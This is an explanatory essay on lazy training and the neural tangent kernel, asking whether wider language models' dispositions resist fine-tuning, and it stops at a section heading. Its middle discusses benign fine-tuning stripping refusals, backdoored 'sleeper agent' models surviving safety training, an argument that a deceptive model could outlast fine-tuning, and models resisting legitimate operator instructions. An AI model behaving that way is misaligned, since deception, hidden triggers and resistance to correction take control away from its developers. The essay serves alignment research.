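# Lazy training, the neural tangent kernel, and how far fine-tuning changes wide networks

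## The question and the background it needs

Lazy training is a regime in which a neural network learns its task while each of its weights barely changes. Since 2018, theorists have shown that very wide networks can train this way, and other researchers have applied the same mathematics to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an already trained language model to a new purpose. Both lines of work bear on whether a large model's size makes its dispositions, good or bad, harder to change by fine-tuning. A disposition here means a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across a class of inputs, such as refusing to help with crimes or flattering the user.

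One line of argument leads to the answer "yes". It needs some vocabulary first.

### Networks, features and training

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights, and a model with "8 billion parameters" has roughly 8 billion of them. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The number of units in a hidden layer is the network's width, written n, and the number of layers is its depth. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, width is the length of the list of numbers that the model carries from layer to layer for each token (a word or a piece of one). Larger models in a family are usually both wider and deeper, so it is easy to mistake a theorem about width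 for one about size.

When an input x passes through the network, each hidden layer produces n activations. These are the network's features, or representations, of x. Write h(x) for the features in the last hidden layer. The final step is a linear map V, the readout, so that the output is

f(x) = V h(x).

In a language model, the readout converts the features into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine each token's probability of coming next.

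A network's answer can change because of a change in either its features or its readout. If an image classifier starts labelling wolves as dogs, its features may no longer differ between the two animals, or they may differ as much as before while the readout now labels both "dog". Freezing everything below the readout and training V alone, a method known as linear probing, allows only the second kind of change. Tomihari and Sato analyse a method that starts with linear probing and then trains the whole network. It does better than either stage by itself, and they give the preservation of the pretrained features as one key reason.

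Training itself is mostly gradient descent. A loss function L measures how badly the network does on the training data, and the gradient gives, for each weight w, the rate at which L would rise if w rose. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little way downhill:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w.

The step size η is the learning rate. The procedure repeats this update many thousands of times, usually on small random batches of data.

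Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they start from random weights and train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) notes that a base model given a question is likely to produce another question. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, which can turn it into a chat model that follows instructions and declines harmful ones. A customer may then fine-tune the chat model again for their own purposes.

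Mathematically, fine-tuning is the same descent from a different starting point. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change in the weights. If θ stands for all the weights of the existing model, fine-tuning looks for the Δθ that minimizes

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where uᵢ is a user's message in the training set, sᵢ the standing instructions that precede it, and aᵢ the answer that the model should give. Much of what follows turns on how large Δθ is and what it does to h(x).

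Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a very common alternative that takes fewer computing resources, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, so the model computes with W + BA. Here B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension r, the rank, is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, while full fine-tuning would train almost 17 million. LoRA restricts the form of the change but does not confine it to the readout, since the matrices it adds to are usually in the hidden layers.

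### A model that refuses, then learns something else

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model from Meta that refuses to give instructions for robbing a bank. They trained one copy with LoRA, at rank 16, for 200 steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They gave another copy the same amount of training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Neither dataset contains anything to suggest that robbing banks is acceptable. When given the same request after training, the Alpaca copy set out a plan for the heist, while the GSM8K copy still refused.

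Before any fine-tuning, the Llama model complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests in the test set. After LoRA on Alpaca or on either of two similar instruction collections, it complied with between 34% and 59%, depending on the dataset and the random seed. After LoRA on mathematics or medical questions, compliance stayed between 0.3% and 1.4%. Full fine-tuning on the instruction collections raised compliance more than LoRA did, to between 53.5% and 84.4%.

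The change is spillover, because the model's outputs shifted on inputs that the fine-tuning data did not cover. It also looks like forgetting, the loss of earlier learned behaviour through later training. Qi and colleagues had reported the effect three years earlier in Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They named forgetting and a built-in tension between helpfulness and harmlessness as possible causes.

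Refusal rates alone cannot show why a model complies with harmful requests. Cao and colleagues point out that a model might comply because its internal states no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It might equally comply while still separating them as well as ever. The two models would behave identically but need different repairs.

The opening question is whether the same fine-tuning would weaken the same disposition less in a wider model, and why. Showing that an eight-billion-parameter model loses most of its refusals in 200 steps doesn't answer this on its own, because it provides no comparison with a wider model.

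### The inference, premise by premise

The argument that it would runs as follows.

1. **Wider networks move each weight less.** For a given task, the change that gradient descent makes to any single weight shrinks as n grows.
2. **Networks whose weights move so little keep their features.** For any input x, h(x) is nearly the same after training as before.
3. **Large models train in that regime.** This has to hold for the way developers actually pretrain and fine-tune them, and not only for idealized networks.
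4. **What fine-tuning changes is therefore the readout.** The network puts its old features to a new use.
5. **Unchanged representations mean unchanged dispositions.** If the model still represents a request as it did before, it keeps its tendency to respond as it did before.

From these it would follow that dispositions persist through fine-tuning, and persist more strongly the larger the model.

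The first two premises come from the theory of the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how far training on one input moves the output on another. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 primer for alignment researchers, lists among the theory's key results that parameters change less during training as width goes to infinity. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* states the second premise, that to first order the functions individual neurons compute do not change at all and "only the output function does". The post presents this as a defect in the theory, since real networks plainly do learn features. The inference, however, needs the premise to be true of real networks.

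The third premise extends the result from networks with random starting weights to pretrained ones. *Explaining and Predicting Fine-Tuning in Large Models via Linearization* makes a similar extension, citing the theory of wide networks to support a linear approximation to the fine-tuning of large language models. Its approximation applies to a modified form of fine-tuning, with an added penalty that pulls the weights back toward their pretrained values.

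A line of algebra shows what the fourth premise involves. Suppose fine-tuning changes the readout by ΔV and the features by Δh(x). The new output is

(V + ΔV)(h(x) + Δh(x)) = V h(x) + ΔV h(x) + V Δh(x) + ΔV Δh(x).

The first term on the right is the old output. The second is the effect of changing the readout while keeping the old features. The premise is that Δh(x) is tiny, so the last two terms can be dropped.

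Some observations of language models resemble this picture. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* traces refusal in chat models to one direction in activation space, and finds that the same direction exists in the base models before they are trained to refuse. Safety fine-tuning therefore seems to use an existing feature. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) describe the wider disagreement over whether fine-tuning builds new mechanisms that displace the old computation or mostly redirects mechanisms the base model already had. However, redirecting existing mechanisms can involve more than changing the final linear map, so evidence of redirection does not necessarily show that only that map changed.

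No theorem supports the fifth premise, which is a claim about where dispositions reside. In the running example, a tendency to refuse might consist in how the hidden layers represent a harmful request, in which case stable features would protect it. The inference depends on this account. But the tendency might also depend on how later parts of the network use that representation, which the fourth premise allows to change.

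No single author seems to have made the full chain of argument, and the closest published arguments each leave out different parts. Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, reason that wider networks move less in weight space when they learn a new task, and so should lose less of an old one. They study accuracy on sequences of image-recognition tasks. Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2025), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, restate that hypothesis and explain that extra width lets a network enter the regime where weights stay close to their starting point and features remain constant.

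The closest forerunner in writing on AI alignment is John Wentworth's post *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis*. Wentworth argued that because the parameters of large networks change so little, training approximately selects from a set of functions that the starting weights already determine. His argument concerns training from random weights. Applied to training that starts from a pretrained model, it becomes something close to the inference above, though Wentworth did not take that step. The primer was cautious about any such use. It said the theory reveals "not too much" about alignment, because nobody knew how to express a concept like deception in the theory's terms.

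### What persistence would mean

The five premises apply to good and bad dispositions alike, so if width protects a model's refusals from fine-tuning, it protects the model's faults by the same mechanism.

Developers lose control of fine-tuning once they release a model. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, and some companies sell fine-tuning of closed models. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten adversarial examples, for less than $0.20. They also worried about accidents, such as a company that fine-tunes a model into a tutor for high-school students, assumes the original safety training will carry over, and never checks. It would be comforting if safety training persisted better in larger models, because such attacks would become harder and such accidents less likely without anyone having to design for it.

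Some researchers design training so that its effects persist through fine-tuning. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that suppresses a chosen subject during pretraining, so that recovering the knowledge later takes a great deal of fine-tuning. In experiments with medical text, larger models could require more of that fine-tuning for the same sacrifice in general performance. The persistence therefore increased with scale, but it was produced by deliberate suppression and not by width alone.

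The worrying reading is that a disposition that resists tampering by strangers would also resist correction by developers. Developers use fine-tuning to repair models, and they often discover a fault only after the expensive part of training is over. In the best-known case, which is artificial, Anthropic planted backdoors in language models, meaning harmful behaviours that a trigger phrase sets off, and then tried to train them away. According to *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post about an attempt to replicate the work, Anthropic found in 2024 that safety training did not remove the backdoors and that the backdoors were more persistent in larger models.

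Mark Xu's *Pre-Training + Fine-Tuning Favors Deception* raises a similar worry for a different reason. The post considers a model that performs well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. Xu argued that such a model would already understand most of the training process and would probably have foreseen the fine-tuning. To correct it, fine-tuning would have to change the model's goal before the model worked out what the new training rewarded. Xu expected the model to work this out first and remain deceptive. The argument relies on the model's competence, not its width, and assumes that pretraining gives the model goals, which a commenter on the post doubted for language models.

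Real models may not be simply persistent or fragile. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) calls alignment "selectively sticky" because later fine-tuning can weaken safety behaviour, while particular decisions resist a legitimate instruction from the business that operates the model. In some conditions, fine-tuning with LoRA increased that resistance. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* distinguishes between kinds of disposition. Its author somewhat expects that developers can overcome the inertia of easily noticed, well-scoped behaviours by creating training data that counters them, but suspects that more abstract or global attitudes and goals could be quite difficult to change quickly. If so, refusing to help rob a bank, which is easy to define and test for, may be a poor guide to the dispositions that would matter most.

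## Why wide networks can learn while each weight barely moves

A network's output depends only on its input and its weights, so the network can learn only if its weights change. Each weight changes less as width grows, but a wider network also has more weights. Gradient descent moves each one in the direction that reduces the loss, and many small changes can add up to a large change in the output. Neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory makes this precise.

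### From weights to outputs

Take a network with a single output f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the weights and θ₀ for their starting values. Near θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) has one entry for each weight, which is the rate at which the output on x changes as that weight increases. These entries are the tangent features of x. Linearization means replacing the network by the right-hand side. The linearized model is linear in the weights but usually not in x, since the tangent features can depend on x in a complicated way. It is simple because its features are fixed, so training can only change how much each one counts.

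Now suppose the training data consist of inputs xᵢ with targets yᵢ, and the loss is half the sum of squared errors. Write rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) for the residual on example i, the gap between what the data ask for and what the network outputs. When the steps are very small, gradient descent moves the weights at the rate

dθ/dt = η Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(xᵢ).

By the chain rule, the output on any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt. Substituting the line above gives

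df(x)/dt = η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) rᵢ, where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The function K is the neural tangent kernel. If two inputs have similar tangent features, K is large, and a training step that raises the output on one also raises it on the other. If their tangent features are at right angles, K is zero, and a step on one doesn't change the output on the other, at least at first.

This equation holds for a differentiable network of any width, but the gradients depend on the current weights, so K changes during training. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the kernel as apparently hopeless to work with because it sums over every parameter, varies during training and depends on the random starting weights. In a network of infinite width, the variation and the randomness both disappear.

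With K constant, the residuals r on the training set obey dr/dt = −ηKr, where K is the matrix of kernel values for every pair of training examples. The solution is r(t) = e^(−ηKt) r(0), so the component of r along each eigenvector of K shrinks exponentially at a rate set by the corresponding eigenvalue. Training the network then amounts to kernel regression, an older statistical method that predicts the output for a new input from that input's similarity to the training examples.

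### Why the kernel stays constant

A network with one hidden layer shows where the constancy comes from. Let

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x),

where wⱼ holds the weights into hidden unit j, σ is the nonlinear function and aⱼ is the unit's readout weight. The factor 1/√n keeps the starting output about the same size at every width, because a sum of n random terms of mixed sign grows roughly as √n. Taking the gradient with respect to all the weights and multiplying out gives

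K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σⱼ [σ(wⱼ·x) σ(wⱼ·x′) + aⱼ² σ′(wⱼ·x) σ′(wⱼ·x′) (x·x′)].

The first term in the bracket comes from the readout weights and the second from the hidden weights. The kernel is an average over n units whose starting weights are independent random draws. By the law of large numbers, the average converges to a fixed value as n grows, so two very wide networks with different random weights start with almost the same kernel.

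The kernel also has to stay nearly constant during training. The gradient for each weight contains the factor 1/√n, but K, which sets how fast the outputs change, does not shrink with n. A wide network therefore reaches its targets in about the same training time as a narrower one, and in that time each weight moves by roughly 1/√n. Each unit's contribution to the average that makes up K changes by a similarly small amount, so the average changes by no more than that.

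This reasoning is circular because it uses a well-behaved kernel to show that the weights move little, and small movement to show that the kernel stays well behaved. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* how proofs avoid this circularity. As long as the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive floor, the loss falls exponentially, which limits the total length of the path the weights can travel. In a wide enough network, a path that short cannot bring the eigenvalue down to the floor. There is therefore no first moment at which it gets there, so the eigenvalue stays above the floor throughout training.

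Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved two results about fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. The first is that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel at the start of training converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights. The second is that the kernel then stays constant throughout training. Both results assume independent, normally distributed starting weights and a finite dataset. The second also requires a smooth nonlinearity and a total training signal that stays bounded as width grows. The proofs take the layers to infinite width one after another. In the paper's experiment, the kernel of a network of width 500 grew visibly over 200 training steps, while at width 10,000 it hardly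 changed.

In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) derived rates for the convergence when the width n of all the hidden layers grows together. Their theorem assumes squared loss, a learning rate below a threshold set by the kernel's eigenvalues, and a limiting kernel whose smallest eigenvalue is above zero. Under these conditions, with probability close to 1, the network's output on any given input of bounded size stays within order 1/√n of the linearized network's output throughout training. The kernel also changes by at most order 1/√n, and the total distance the weights move does not grow with n.

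Lee and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of width n on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. Relative to their starting size, the first and last layers' weights changed in proportion to 1/√n. The weights between hidden layers changed in proportion to 1/n, because there are n² of them and each can change less for the same combined effect. They also trained a more realistic network, a wide residual network (a standard image-recognition design) with 1,024 channels per layer, on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its outputs closely matched those of its linearization.

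Two of their observations matter for language models. The approximation's error grew with the size of the dataset, though extra width could offset this. The error could also become much worse late in training under cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, because some outputs grow indefinitely instead of settling at a target.

### An example to check by hand

The whole effect appears in a network small enough to solve on paper. Let

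f = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ,

where each of the n readout weights aⱼ and n hidden weights wⱼ starts at +1 or −1 at random. There is one input, x = 1, and no nonlinearity, so the features are simply the wⱼ. Training has to raise the output by 1.

The gradient of the output is aⱼ/√n with respect to wⱼ and wⱼ/√n with respect to aⱼ. Each of the 2n weights contributes 1/n to the kernel, so K = 2 at every width. With a residual of 1 and a learning rate of ½, the linearized output rises by ½ × 2 × 1 = 1, which removes the residual in one step.

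In that step each weight moves by 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 at n = 100 and 0.005 at n = 10,000. The vector of all the changes has length √(2n × 1/(4n)) = √½, or about 0.71, at any width. The starting weight vector has length √(2n), so the relative distance is 1/(2√n), or 5% at n = 100 and 0.5% at n = 10,000.

Multiplying out the new weights gives the exact new output:

(1/√n) Σⱼ (aⱼ + wⱼ/(2√n))(wⱼ + aⱼ/(2√n)) = f₀ + 1 + f₀/(4n),

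where f₀ is the old output. The last term is the error of the linear approximation. With random signs f₀ is typically around 1 in size, and if it is exactly 1, the error is 0.0025 at width 100 and 0.000025 at width 10,000. The kernel moves from 2 to 2 + (2f₀ + ½)/n, which is 2.025 in the first case and 2.00025 in the second.

Whether the network has "barely moved" depends on how we measure movement. As width grows, the movement per weight shrinks towards zero, while the total movement and the change in output stay the same.

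Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, show that the constant total follows from a general bound. To change the network's output by a given amount, the weight vector must move at least that amount divided by the gradient's largest length along the path. In the example, the gradient has length √2, so the minimum distance is about 0.71, which is how far the weight vector moves. Adding width cannot reduce this minimum because it leaves the gradient's length unchanged.

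The error of a Taylor expansion depends on the total distance the weights move, not on the largest single movement, so the small movement of each weight doesn't explain why linearization improves with width. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to curvature. The norm of the Hessian, the matrix of the output's second derivatives with respect to the weights, shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so the output becomes closer to a linear function of the weights over the whole region that training crosses. In the example, the only nonzero second derivatives link each aⱼ to its own wⱼ, and each equals 1/√n. The error can then be at most ½ × (1/√n) × ½ = 1/(4√n). The actual error is smaller, f₀/(4n), because the random signs mostly cancel.

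Small movements per weight do not guarantee that the kernel stays nearly constant. Liu and colleagues show this with a wide network whose output passes through one more nonlinear function. The weights can move exactly as they would without that function, yet the kernel changes by an amount that does not vanish with width. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network also generally breaks the linear approximation. A language model computes its scores with a linear readout, so the problem with a nonlinear output applies more to the probabilities computed from those scores than to the scores themselves.

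### Half of the change comes through the features

The example also exposes a gap further along the chain of premises. The fourth premise needs the two terms containing Δh in the earlier expansion to be negligible. Here the readout is V = a/√n and the features are h = w, so all four terms are easy to compute:

- V h, the old output, is f₀.
- ΔV h, the effect of the new readout on the old features, is ½.
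- V Δh, the effect of the old readout on the changed features, is also ½.
- ΔV Δh, the effect of both changes together, is f₀/(4n).

Only the last term becomes negligible in a wide network. Half of what the network learned came from changes in its features, although no feature moved by more than 1/(2√n). Gradient descent moved each feature in the direction that raised the output through its readout weight, so the n contributions of 1/(2n) added up to ½.

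Jacot and colleagues make the same point about deep networks. Each hidden activation changes less as width grows, but together the changes are large enough for the lower layers to learn. The formula for the limiting kernel has separate terms for the last layer and for the layers beneath it. The second premise can therefore be true of each individual feature while the fourth is false. A network in the lazy regime is linear in its tangent features, which include the effects of hidden weights, so lazy training differs from freezing the hidden layers and training only the readout.

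### When the learning rate is too large

The calculation used a learning rate of ½. In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) study the same network with normally distributed weights and a target of zero, and find that whether it trains lazily depends on the learning rate. The linearized network converges only if the learning rate is below 2/K, which is 1 when K = 2. Above that, each step of the linearized network overshoots by more than the last, and its loss grows without limit.

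The real network can still converge at learning rates between 2/K and 4/K. Its output first grows for a number of steps proportional to log n, until it reaches a size of about √n. The kernel, which had been changing by amounts of order 1/n, then begins to fall substantially. Training converges once the kernel is small enough for the chosen learning rate. Lewkowycz and colleagues named this the catapult phase.

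In this network, K is the sum of all the squared weights divided by n. If K falls by an amount that does not shrink with width, the typical weight must also have moved by an amount that does not shrink, so the first premise fails at any width. Practical image-recognition networks showed signs of the same phases, and they often had the best test performance at learning rates above the lazy range.

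### Scale as the cause of laziness

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named lazy training and argued that it comes from the scale of a model's output, which width affects only under some choices of scaling. Multiplying the output of any smooth model by a large number α means that a tiny movement of the weights produces a large change in the output, so the model can fit its data before its gradients change much.

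*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* proves that multiplying a model's output by a large factor α can keep the weights close to their initial values during training. The proof doesn't assume that the model is wide, or even that it is a neural network. If the output starts at zero, then over any fixed training time the weights move by at most order 1/α, and the scaled output stays within order 1/α of the linearized model's scaled output. The proof divides the loss by α² to keep the speed of training comparable as α grows.

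Their criterion for when linearization holds comes from comparing two effects of a single gradient step. One is the fraction by which the loss falls, and the other is the fraction by which the model's gradient changes. Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way while the gradient hardly changes. For squared loss this is guaranteed when

κ = ‖y − f‖ × ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖²

is much less than 1. Here ‖y − f‖ is the size of the starting residual, ‖D²f‖ the norm of the Hessian and ‖Df‖ the norm of the gradient. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model with a large κ might still train lazily.

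In the worked example, the residual is 1, the Hessian norm is 1/√n and the squared gradient norm is 2, so κ = 1/(2√n), the same as the movement per weight. If the factor 1/√n in front of the sum is replaced by an arbitrary multiplier c, each weight has to move by 1/(2cn) to raise the output by 1, and κ again equals this movement. Both therefore depend on width only through the product cn. The table shows four cases, with the learning rate adjusted in each so that one step raises the output by 1 in the linearized model.

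| Width n | Multiplier c | Movement per weight | Total distance | Linearized change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/√n = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1/√n = 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 100 | 10/√n = 1 | 0.005 | 0.071 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1/n = 0.0001 | 0.5 | 71 | 1 |

Making the narrow network's output ten times larger has the same effect on each weight as making the network a hundred times wider. But with a multiplier of 1/n, every weight moves by half its starting size at any width. Chizat and colleagues show that two-layer networks in general become lazy if cn grows without limit as n grows, where c is the output multiplier. This happens when c = 1/√n, but at the critical scaling of c = 1/n the hidden weights keep moving.

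Liu and colleagues object that rescaling does not explain the networks in the original NTK papers. Those networks do not multiply their output by a large α, and their starting error is of ordinary size. Their κ is small because the ratio of curvature to squared gradient falls with width. This account of the mechanism seems right, but it does not show that width is sufficient for lazy training, since the last row of the table describes a very wide network that is not lazy.

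Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, puts the two kinds of behaviour on one scale. If training must be stable and every layer must contribute, only one free choice remains, which Karkada calls richness. The lazy regime is at one end of the scale, and the maximal update parameterization (µP), under which features keep changing at any width, is at the other.

### Lazy networks often learn worse

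A network's designer can therefore choose whether it will be lazy, and experiments by Chizat and colleagues suggest that lazy networks can generalize worse. They first trained small "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" network with three hidden units. With two-dimensional inputs, a lazy student and a non-lazy one both fitted the training data almost perfectly, but only the non-lazy student found the teacher's three features. With 100-dimensional inputs, test error rose as they made the students lazier by enlarging their starting weights. Lazier students still did worse when training was stopped at the best moment. When they widened the students instead, those with the 1/√n multiplier became lazy and generalized poorly, while those with the 1/n multiplier kept a test error close to zero.

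They then tested image recognition on CIFAR-10. Raising α from 1 to 10,000,000 in VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, lowered its accuracy until it levelled off. A widened VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. Older methods that use random or hand-designed features instead of learning them had scored between 82% and 84%, higher than either lazy network.

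The image results are weaker evidence about generalization than they look, because the lazy VGG-11 and ResNet failed to fit even their training images, classifying only 61.0% and 55.0% of them correctly. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some components of the residual shrink extremely slowly. They also cite a linearized network with a specially designed architecture that reached 77.4%. The student networks give cleaner evidence, though on an artificial task.

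*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) later found a similar contrast in networks trained to judge whether two inputs were the same or different. Networks in the rich regime, where features change, learned the abstract relation itself and reached the best attainable accuracy after seeing enough distinct symbols. Lazy networks relied on statistical associations that took a lot of training data to learn.

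All of this is consistent with the theorems. Chizat and colleagues accept that networks with standard random starting weights must become lazy as all their layers grow without limit, but they claim that the networks that perform well are far from that limit. If so, the first premise fits worst for the networks developers most want to build, at least while those networks are learning from scratch.

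### How far the first premise reaches

The first premise is a theorem for networks with random starting weights, a 1/√n scaling, a small enough learning rate and a fixed amount of data. Each of these conditions limits how well the theorem supports the inference about fine-tuning.

Developers choose the scaling, so checking the premise requires knowing how they set the multipliers and learning rates, not just the model's width. The theorems also keep the dataset fixed as n goes to infinity, whereas developers usually train larger language models on more data. Finally, the theorems need a random start because the law of large numbers, which made the kernel predictable, relied on independent weights. Pretrained weights are far from independent, so extending the result to fine-tuning needs a separate argument.

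Even when all the conditions hold, the premise limits how far each weight moves, not how much the network's behavior changes. The output changed by the same amount in every row of the table. Greater width doesn't shrink the kernel either, so the output for an input outside the training set can shift as much in a very wide network as in a narrow one if that input shares tangent features with the training examples.

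## Whether large models are trained so that their features stay fixed

The third premise is that developers train large models in the lazy regime. Whether a wide network trains in this regime depends on its parameterization, the rule for how starting weights, multipliers and learning rates change with width, because the parameterization affects which infinite-width limit the network approaches.

### Two limits and the choice between them

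Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified these rules for fully connected networks. In the family they studied, the learning rate and each layer's multiplier and starting weights scale as powers of the width n. Some choices make training diverge as the network widens, and others leave the output stuck at its starting value. Yang and Hu proved that for every other choice, either the last hidden layer's features change by an amount that does not vanish in the infinite-width limit, or the outputs in that limit follow gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The proof assumes stochastic gradient descent, particular smooth nonlinearities and a number of training steps that does not grow with width.

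The worked example has a feature-learning limit when its multiplier is 1/n instead of 1/√n. Each weight's gradient is then 1/n in size and the kernel is 2/n, so raising the output by 1 in a single step takes a learning rate of n/2, which moves every weight by 0.5 at any width.

Suppose aⱼ and wⱼ start with the same sign in half of the units and opposite signs in the other half, so the output starts at zero. After the step, both weights have size 1.5 in the first half and 0.5 in the second, and the output is (1.5² − 0.5²)/2 = 1. Training has strengthened the units that raise the output and weakened those that lower it, and the kernel has grown by a quarter.

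After this first step, the network's output is exactly the same as the linearized model's, but the second step differs. If the target rises to 2 and the learning rate stays the same, the linearized model adds another 1, while the real network adds 1.5 and overshoots. With the 1/√n multiplier, the real network's second step would add 1.005 at width 100 and 1.00005 at width 10,000.

| In the worked example | NTK scaling | µP |
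|---|---|---|
| Output multiplier | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Learning rate | ½ | n/2 |
| Change in each feature, first step | 1/(2√n) | ½ |
| Relative change in the kernel, first step | 1/(4n) | ¼ |
| Output added by the second step | 1 + 1/(2n) | 1.5 |

The µP column shows µP for a network with one hidden layer, a form that theorists had earlier studied as the mean-field limit. Its learning rate grows with n only to cancel the 1/n in the gradient. Yang and Hu also give an equivalent version in which the weights absorb the factors of n and the learning rate is constant. We therefore can't tell much about laziness from a learning rate without also knowing the multipliers and the optimizer.

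### Pretraining would be useless in the lazy limit

Yang and Hu showed that, in the kernel limit, pretraining doesn't change how similar inputs are to one another in the last hidden layer's representation. The similarities are the same as at random initialization, so a new readout trained on the pretrained features would do no better than one trained on the features of an untrained network. They also showed that this remains true if the whole network is fine-tuned along with the new readout.

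They illustrated the point with Word2Vec, an early method for learning representations of words from text. In the NTK limit, the representations of American cities and states were essentially random. In the feature-learning networks, cities separated from states, more clearly as width increased. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the classification to adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient and are standard for language models. Pretraining is still futile in the lazy limit for these optimizers.

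The argument covers only fine-tuning that discards the pretrained readout, whereas developers who turn a base language model into a chat model usually keep it. Yang and Hu acknowledge that pretraining in the lazy limit is not necessarily worthless when the readout is kept, but in their experiments on learning from a few examples, the lazy limit still did far worse than the feature-learning limit.

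Even so, the third premise cannot hold exactly for pretraining. The inference is about whether representations built in pretraining persist, and a network in the lazy limit would not have built any. The inference holds only if the model's features change a great deal in pretraining and then hardly at all in fine-tuning.

### Why standard scaling still learns features

Most developers use what theorists call the standard parameterization rather than NTK scaling, according to *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025). They draw each unit's starting weights at random, with variance inversely proportional to the unit's number of inputs. They use one learning rate for all layers and retune it at each model size.

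In theory, networks with standard scaling should train lazily. Yang and Hu found that the outputs diverge as the width n grows unless the learning rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. At a learning rate of order 1/n, the network is in the kernel regime and its features change by only about 1/√n. Yet real networks with standard scaling clearly learn features, and their best learning rate often falls only about as fast as 1/√n, which at large widths is far above the supposed limit.

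Haas and colleagues tested two explanations and rejected both. The first was the catapult phase, in which training starts out unstable and then settles down by itself. They analysed the same two-layer linear model under standard scaling and found that it still needed a learning rate of order 1/n. The second was that weight updates and activations might become less aligned during a long run, which would weaken the effect of each update. In transformers, this alignment declined over about 2,000 batches, but the decline hardly depended on width.

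They attribute this to the loss function. The theory's stability limit comes from the readout. A gradient step changes the readout weights by the learning rate times the error signal times the features. Multiplying by the features again gives the change in the output, a sum of n terms of the same sign, so the output changes in proportion to the learning rate times n. At a learning rate of 1/√n, the outputs therefore grow as √n.

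Under squared loss, the error signal is f − y, which grows with the output f, so each update is larger than the last and training diverges. Under cross-entropy, the error signal is p − y, where p is the probability the model assigns to an answer and y is 0 or 1. This signal never exceeds 1 in size, however large the model's scores become, so the gradients that reach the lower layers stay bounded even as the model grows extremely confident.

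Haas and colleagues proved that this allows a range of learning rates, between 1/n and 1/√n, in which the scores grow without bound as width increases but training remains stable. Squared loss has no such range. In the hidden layers above the first, features change in proportion to the learning rate times √n. If the learning rate falls as 1/n, making a network four times wider halves that change. If it falls as 1/√n, the change stays the same and the scores double. Throughout the range, the first layer's features change less as width increases.

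The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Haas and colleagues trained fully connected networks up to width 16,384 and GPT-style language models up to width 4,096, or 1.4 billion parameters. With plain gradient descent and cross-entropy, the best learning rate for the language models fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the width. With squared loss, the best rate for the fully connected networks fell roughly as 1/n.

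The scaling is different under Adam, which moves every weight by about the same amount whatever the size of its gradient. The hidden features then change by the same amount at any width n if the learning rate falls as 1/n. The best learning rates for language models fell more slowly, at nearly 1/√n, when the models had trainable scale factors in their normalization layers, as most modern ones do. Without those factors, the best rates fell at a pace closer to 1/n. The learning rate did not fall fast enough in either case to freeze the hidden features.

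The paper's proofs cover only fully connected networks trained for a fixed number of steps, and they establish the largest stable learning rate. In experiments, the best learning rate was close to this maximum, but this failed in one setting, which combined standard starting weights with µP learning rates on image data. Still, language models are trained with cross-entropy, so the kernel limit of standard scaling is a poor guide to their pretraining.

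### Models that use µP or a relative of it

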